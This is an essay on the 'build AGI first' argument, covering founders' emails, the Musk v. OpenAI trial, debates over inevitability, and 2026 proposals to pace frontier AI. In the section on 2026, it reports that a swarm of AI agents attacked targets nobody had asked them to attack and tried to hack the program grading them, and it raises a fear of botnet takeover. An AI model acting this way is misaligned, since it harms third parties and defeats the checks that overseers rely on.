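# The "build AGI first" argument: how AI developers justify building what they fear, and how critics explain the belief

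## What the argument says and how the founders first stated it

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems were founded by people who thought the technology might be catastrophic. Their reasoning, the build-first argument, was that others would build it anyway and that it was safer to build it themselves. Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, gave an early version of the argument in an email to the entrepreneur Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and that his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked Musk about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI". It would recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers, use a nonprofit so that the technology would belong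 to the world, and give staff startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". That December, Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI.

The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with the rest of the founders' published correspondence. Most of the messages come from court filings, and the others come from posts in which OpenAI defended itself. The record therefore contains what one side or the other found useful, with many redactions.

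Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Companies word the definition differently, and OpenAI's own wording varies. Its Charter of April 2018 refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the looser "generally smarter than humans". A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future.

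### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises, here in the voice of a founder:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
2. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than the likely alternative.
3. Being at the front lets us do things for safety that we could not do from behind.
4. Our taking part does not speed up or worsen the race by enough to cancel the gain.

The conclusion is that we should build, and fast enough to stay at the front.

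The first premise sets the baseline. If nobody else were about to build AGI, there would be no careless rival to compare the careful lab with, and any danger it created would count in full against it. The second and third premises describe separate benefits, since a lab that never reaches AGI first could still find safety methods that its rivals adopt. The fourth premise covers the harm. Roughly, a founder has to multiply the chance that one more lab changes who reaches AGI first by the difference in danger between the two builders, add whatever good the lab does while at the frontier, and subtract the danger from a faster or more crowded race.

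Altman's email has the first two premises and the conclusion. The third appears once the founders begin to work out what competing will require. In July 2017 Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, sent Musk a list of what the organisation needed in order to build safe AGI. It had to have "the best AI results each year", go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with the funding for this, they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The Charter also states the premise, saying that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

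In their papers, the founders mostly express the fourth premise as a worry. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He wrote that a lab in that position "might in fact be making things worse" by continuing to publish its research, since Google could copy any advance and run it at scale. The same day, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Three months later, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

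OpenAI has also justified building AGI by its benefits. *Planning for AGI and beyond* called the risks serious and said that because the upside is so great, the company did not believe stopping was possible or desirable. The claim that stopping is impossible belongs to the build-first argument, which gives someone who would prefer that nobody built AGI a reason to build it anyway, as the lesser evil. The claim that stopping is undesirable doesn't depend on there being a rival, so a person who wants AGI for its benefits can reject the first premise and still build. Altman and Brockman have since treated at least the pace as something people can choose. In November 2026 they asked labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

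### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. There was no earlier AGI company for it to counter. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Hassabis cared more about curing diseases and making scientific discoveries than about who would dominate the technology. Musk saw DeepMind as the threat. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote to Brockman in February 2016. He added that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had guessed that its chance of creating such a mind within two or three years was probably above 10%.

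OpenAI was founded as a response to Google. In June 2015 Altman proposed that its mission should be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He also advised holding back a public letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way. By the following spring the founders were emphasizing the need to spread the technology widely. Brockman, preparing answers for *Wired*, wrote that many AI agents of about equal capability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk told an aide that they had created OpenAI because it was wise to make sure no single company or person controlled AI.

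In January 2016 an outsider, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever largely agreed. He replied that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware. He thought sharing was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped recruitment, but that OpenAI should become less open as AGI drew near, and Musk answered "Yup".

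In 2017 the founders used the argument against one another. They had concluded that a nonprofit could not pay for the computing power AGI would need, and were negotiating a for-profit company in which Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whereas OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also had questions for Altman ("Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"), and admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from raising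 their concerns about control sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018.

The account of what Musk planned to do next comes mainly from his opponents. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and two colleagues wrote that Musk left saying Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself, inside Tesla. His emails fit that account. On 1 February 2018 he wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small. He launched an AI company, xAI, in 2023, and it has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX.

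Before that, in 2021, a group of departing OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic. AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders among its founders. Their fullest early statement of purpose, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), makes a case about research and has little to do with keeping AGI out of particular hands. The founders wrote that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, they added, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. This is the third premise at length, and the fourth comes directly after it. Anthropic conceded that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said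 that too much caution would leave the most careful groups studying systems far behind the frontier. To handle this trade-off, Anthropic at the time published little of its work on raising capabilities. It also kept the first version of its model Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before releasing any version to the public.

*Core views* also includes a condition under which the conclusion fails. Anthropic described three possibilities for how hard safety will be. In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely enough. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's task in that case would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development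 of dangerous AI. The founders added that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which makes the condition hard to apply.

The shortest version from any of the companies is in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "peculiar", since it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and develops it anyway. They call this "a calculated bet" and argue that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off when some of the leading developers put safety first than when all of them care less about it. They also describe commercial success as central to the mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

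Sutskever drew a different lesson about commerce. In 2023 he helped remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, but the company reversed the decision within days. In 2024 he left and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). 余 (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, on the Chinese site Huxiu, that SSI planned to go directly to a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, without releasing products along the way or facing short-term commercial pressure. This plan keeps the conclusion that one should build the technology but rejects the idea that a careful lab must sell things to stay at the front. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might soon show a product.

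Anyone who trusts the current leaders less than they trust themselves can accept the argument's first premise, claim the second, and start another lab. The founders of OpenAI did this in response to Google, and Musk later did it in response to both Google and OpenAI.

### What the trial added

Musk's suit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On his first day of testimony, Musk traced OpenAI's founding to a 2015 conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said was untroubled by the dangers he described. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," Musk said, meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). This is Musk's account of a private conversation, but the wider motive has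 better support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports pre-trial evidence that he and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook would. In a December 2018 email, Musk wrote, "Humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." OpenAI had redacted the name when it published the email, but a trial exhibit revealed it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

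Altman gave a similar reason, but his example was Musk. He testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". He described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. An employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plan for AGI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

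The court did not rule on the argument itself. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers AI's safety risks were not on trial, though she remarked that Musk, despite his warnings, was building a company "in the exact same space". In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground, so the court never decided which founder was faithful to the original purpose. Musk has said he will appeal.

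Two months later Musk conceded more than any witness had at the trial. He told the editor of *The Economist* that his backing of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he had wanted to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). That amounts to giving up the fourth premise for the lab he helped found. But he was also a competitor of OpenAI and had just lost to it in court, so the admission was less damaging to him than it might seem.

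### Safer from what?

The founders used "safe" to mean at least three different things. The essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* similarly divides fears of an AI dictatorship by whether the dictator would be a government, the AI itself, or whoever controls the company.

One version of the build-first argument concerns accidents. An AI system might pursue goals that nobody gave it, which would endanger everyone regardless of who built it. Anthropic compared the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. In this version, the second premise holds only if a lab has better alignment methods, or more patience, than its rivals. In January 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and he wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, which means preferring a rival's victory to a catastrophe.

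Another version concerns control by a rival company. The fear is that AGI will work as its owner intends but belong to the wrong owner. Musk feared this from Google, and Sutskever and Brockman came to fear it from Musk. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under its nonprofit, attributes a related belief to the founders, that a commercial developer with a profit motive would harm the public. Better alignment does not help against this danger and may increase it, because a reliably obedient system gives its owner more power. The second premise here requires good governance, which is what the founders fell out over. Being first also matters far more in this version. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage. He also said that the "winner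 take all" struggle is itself a threat to humanity.

The last of the three versions concerns a rival state and is the least developed in the founding papers. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed entirely and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to "Government project (when: ??)". Musk was worried about theft, which is as much a reason not to build as to build, because a lab that reaches the frontier first creates something for a rival state to steal. In April 2018 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that the United States needed more academic support for AI to ensure that it "continues to define the frontier" (Clark 2018).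 His recommendation concerned talent and national leadership, and he did not present the American lead as a matter of safety.

Different versions of the argument can recommend opposite policies. Publishing research keeps one company from monopolising AGI, but it also gives the work to careless builders and foreign governments. Secrecy protects against theft but concentrates power in whoever keeps the secret. Altman barely addressed this conflict in his June 2015 plan, where he wrote that "the distributed version of the future" "seems the safest". Seven months later, Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI would eventually have to stop sharing its science.

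## "It will be built anyway": is AGI inevitable?

The premise that someone will build AGI soon, whatever the founders do, can mean that people will build it eventually, that they will build it at about the same time even if one company stays out, or that no agreement between companies or governments could delay it. Someone might be certain that AGI will exist by 2100 and still think that one well-funded lab brings the date forward by five years, or that a treaty could push it back by twenty.

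The claim that AGI will arrive eventually does little to justify starting a lab. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 if a founder stayed out and in 2035 if the founder joined in. Joining would then leave the world ten fewer years for alignment research and political preparation. The argument for joining works better if the two dates are close together, so that staying out gains almost no time and only removes a careful builder from the field. It also depends on agreements being out of reach, or nearly so. If the companies could delay AGI jointly, working for that delay would be an alternative to building, and perhaps a better one. The argument can still hold without proof that agreement is impossible, as long as the effort would probably fail and a safer lab would do more good. A company can also build and campaign for limits at the same time.

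In practice, defenders mostly argue that AGI will arrive eventually. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, he asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, not whether Google would develop it just as soon without a new competitor. Askell and Carlsmith also don't specify a date when they write "if powerful AI is coming regardless" in *Claude's Constitution*.

The claim about timing ("it would happen just as soon without us") is also much more plausible for a lab in 2026 than it was for OpenAI at its founding in 2015. Few organisations were aiming at AGI then, and Musk now says his backing of OpenAI sped up the race. In July 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the speed of AI progress. If one of their companies closed, the others would carry on. The claim has become more plausible partly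 because earlier founders acted on the same belief.

### The case for inevitability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the fullest recent case for inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He described humanity's transition to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", and called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method is simple. Such systems almost emerge by themselves given enough data and computing power, so their creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He also pointed to scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. Predictable returns remove much of the uncertainty that usually keeps investors and governments from paying for a new technology, and as computing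 gets cheaper, more groups can afford to build these systems.

If one company declined to build the technology, Amodei continued, others would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the economic and military value was so great and nobody could enforce a ban on them. He said trillions of dollars a year were at stake. Even simple measures, such as export controls on advanced chips, had largely failed to win support from American policymakers.

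The transistor argument concerns only whether AGI arrives eventually. On timing, Amodei says little more than that others would be nearly as fast. Anthropic has similarly said that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) repeats those words in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on a later Amodei essay. Anthropic's point is probably right for a single American lab with several close rivals.

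The argument is less convincing for the United States as a whole, and Amodei's own proposals weaken it. In the January essay, he wanted to deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, to slow them by a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. He had told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that a country two years ahead could perhaps use six months of its lead for safety. Anthropic likewise argues, in two scenarios for 2028, that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anyone who accepts this reasoning thinks policy can change when China builds AGI, possibly by years.

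An American slowdown might delay China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and that they could also steal American algorithms and models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The size of the effect is uncertain, but according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, Amodei wants a crackdown on both distillation and theft, which would make little sense if Chinese labs could advance just as fast without them.

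Amodei's argument also depends on how much harm a Chinese lead would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a short Chinese lead would be tolerable, China's continued development is a weaker reason against slowing down.

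### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, made an influential case against inevitability in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She wrote it largely for people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it as hopeless. Her main evidence was a list of technologies that people have slowed or left alone out of caution or for ethical reasons, despite the prospect of money, health or power, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She noted that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about half a million people a year worldwide.

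Some valuable technologies were delayed even though nobody was trying to hold them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace used this delay to argue that economic forces are weaker than they look in hindsight.

Grace's closest parallel to AI is the genetic modification of people. It could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of embryos that became babies. Grace also disputed the idea that incentives push everyone to build AGI. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone gains nothing by building it first, so the pressure to race depends partly on how dangerous the developers believe AGI is.

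The examples show that people do not always build what pays, but they are a poor guide to what would happen with AI. Most of these restraints did little harm to a country whose neighbours ignored them. A country that gives up nuclear power has to get its electricity some other way, but it does not fall under the control of countries that keep their reactors. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They replaced the moratorium with safety rules at the Asilomar conference in February 1975, before the technique had made anyone rich. Genetically modified children would take decades to repay a government's investment, whereas an AI lab can sell a new model as soon as it is ready.

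Nuclear weapons offered an immediate military reward, and states showed partial restraint in building them. Nine states have them, fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that the number might reach fifteen to twenty-five in the 1970s. But inspectors can look for enriched uranium and the plants that make it, whereas training an AI model uses general-purpose computers, and people can email a better training method to another country.

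AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Amodei's plan for holding back authoritarian states depends on that bottleneck. If chip controls can delay a country against its will, they could also help enforce an agreement that countries had chosen to join. Even if Grace's examples showed only a delay of a few years rather than permanent prevention, that would be enough to undermine the claim that AGI will arrive on the same date whatever anyone does.

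### Rotblat and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which Altman took as his model in 2015, began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, which worried physicists who had fled the Nazis. Two of these physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the British government in 1940 that such a bomb was feasible. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from it, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.

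Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reasoned in the same way. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled that he first tried to put the idea out of his mind. He then persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He joined the Los Alamos laboratory early in 1944.

By then the fear of a German bomb was out of date. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to work. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. Around the same time James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told Rotblat that the Germans had abandoned their project. Rotblat asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually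 describe him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and they tested the first bomb in July. Rotblat thought the most common reason for staying was curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and felt the debate about using the bomb could wait. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Most, in his view, had no scruples and were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work. This is one man's recollection after forty years, but Robert Wilson, another Los Alamos physicist, gave a similar account of himself. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), he said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany fell, and that nobody around him had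 been thinking of it.

The physicists who expected that someone would eventually build nuclear weapons were right, but Germany was far behind the United States. Their work also helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. The one it tested in August 1949 closely followed the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence. In 1944, Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to seek joint control. They refused, so nobody found out whether an early approach would have worked.

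In one respect, today's AI companies have a better case than the physicists had. AI labs publish results and sell products, so a founder can see that the rivals are real, whereas Germany worked in secret and nobody in Britain in 1940 could check how far it had got. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable when the work began, but the project continued after that fear had gone because by then there were other reasons to continue, some of them serious. An AI company that justifies itself by its rivals' progress would have to keep checking how close they are, and decide in advance what it would do if they fell behind or agreed to stop.

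### How the developers' position moved in 2026

Amodei's view that nobody could substantially slow AI changed within the year. Some people at Anthropic were already taking restraint seriously. In March, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argued that safe development depends on progress in safety, good evaluation of risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was giving his own views.

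In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei wanted the US government to be able to block models that fail safety tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. He added that governments might need more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not yet want us to "get ahead of ourselves".

The staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. It asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), 1,134 employees of frontier companies had signed by that day, and the total later reached 1,171. They included Amodei, Kaplan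 and Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories wanted it to be possible to slow AI research down if it began to accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the familiar claim that others would build AGI just as soon. But they described the lack of an agreement as a lack of tools, and people can develop tools. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beneath the statement that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally, so "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

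On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Four days earlier, one of Anthropic's researchers, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned over the danger. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts the episode. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network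 of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Parekh lists four possible agreements with Beijing that Amodei considered. Amodei thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but that joint testing of models before release would be hard to enforce. He thought a speed limit on AI improving itself, similar to the American and Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

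Both of Amodei's reasons concern how dangerous the speed has become. Neither shows that slowing down has become easier since January, when he called it untenable. His account of the past also shifted. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to teach them much about dangerous behaviour, and it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reason to think a pause would not have been useful in 2023, but it leaves open whether one was possible. In his defence, a visible danger can change what rivals and governments will accept, so a slowdown may have become more feasible as the risk grew. But then inevitability depends partly on opinion, including that of the people who run AI companies.

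Altman agreed the same day. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Parekh says others also agreed, including Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

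President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins", and blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). The first refusal in September thus came from the White House, although founders have usually assumed that China would be the country to refuse a slowdown. The White House softened a little afterwards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the administration with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommended arrangements like his embedded evaluators across the industry.

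Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, wrote that the proposal might be sincere but would also benefit the leading labs strategically. Neither point shows that a slowdown is impossible, and the leaders are more likely to agree to one if they benefit from it. Karpf holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because profit drives the development of technology and regulation changes what is profitable.

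It was harder to say what the companies would be agreeing to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguished pacing from a pause because pacing means choosing how fast to go, which can involve speeding up as well as slowing down. He added that nobody yet knew what pacing would mean in practice. On 30 November Altman and Brockman offered one answer, a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin reports that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

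Their suggested metric, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would score 8, and lower scores are better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity alone would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. Labs could therefore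 keep building more dangerous systems without breaching the limit. Still, two of the industry's closest rivals were now comparing measurements for a limit on their own products, although Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable in January.

### "We would slow down if others did"

Anthropic has not accepted a pause. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was still "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he backed a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. If he would welcome that freeze, he mostly objects to pausing while others continue.

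A developer who says "we would slow down if others did" still assumes that rivals would build AGI at about the same time, since otherwise it could slow down alone. But it no longer assumes that AGI is coming whatever anyone decides. The outcome depends on the choices of a fairly small number of companies and governments, including the developer. AGI would be inevitable only if the condition for slowing down were so demanding that nobody could ever meet it. A freeze that covers every country and that everyone can verify comes close to that. An agreement among American labs is much easier to reach, and Amodei supports one.

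The companies' actions so far suggest they have some room to slow down alone, though perhaps not much. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The law that Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, rather than 14.

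Whether an American agreement would be enough depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the United States might use part of its lead over China to slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's position is roughly that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

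Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. He accepts that a determined rival can be a reason to build. Amodei, by contrast, would keep building, but more slowly, until there is an agreement that includes China.

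## "Better us than them": the claim to be the more responsible developer

A determined rival gives a company good reason to build AGI only if the company would build it more safely or use it better. Nearly every founder has claimed this of their own lab. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence safely, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that each executive thinks he alone has the best chance of doing so.

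### The symmetry problem

Many employees of rival labs also believe that their own lab is the responsible one. At most one lab can be the most responsible, so most of the people who believe this about their employer must be wrong. An outsider therefore learns very little from their confidence. Suppose that 90% of staff at the most responsible of four labs would call it the most responsible, and that 80% of staff at each of the other three would say the same of theirs. Someone who picks a lab at random has a 25% chance of picking the most responsible one. If an employee there then says it is the most responsible, the chance rises to about 27%.

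This doesn't show that every lab is wrong. One of them may well be the most responsible, and its staff may have good reasons for thinking so. The build-first argument also doesn't require a lab to be the most responsible. If three labs are all more careful than a fourth, each of the three can truthfully call itself safer than the fourth.

How much a lab reduces the risk then depends on which rival would take its place. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if lab A reaches AGI first, 12% if lab B does and 25% if lab D does. Closing A would raise the risk by two percentage points if B took the lead, but by fifteen if D did. Founders tend to compare themselves with the rival they fear most, which gives the larger figure, but the next lab in line may be almost as careful as they are. A reduction of two points could easily be smaller than the harm from adding a competitor to the race.

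Labs can also disagree about what responsibility means, so two labs could each be the most responsible by their own standard. In April 2026 Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles*). A lab that worries more about accidents or bioweapons will hold some models back, which looks like hoarding to someone who shares Altman's fear.

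Rival labs can each claim to be the more responsible developer, so an outsider who wants to tell them apart needs evidence that would look different at a less responsible lab. A promise is useful evidence if it is specific enough that the company could clearly break it, and more useful if the company has given something up to keep it.

### OpenAI: the Charter, the computing pledge and the new structure

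OpenAI's 2018 Charter addressed the symmetry problem directly by promising to assist any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that neared AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter left the details to be settled case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

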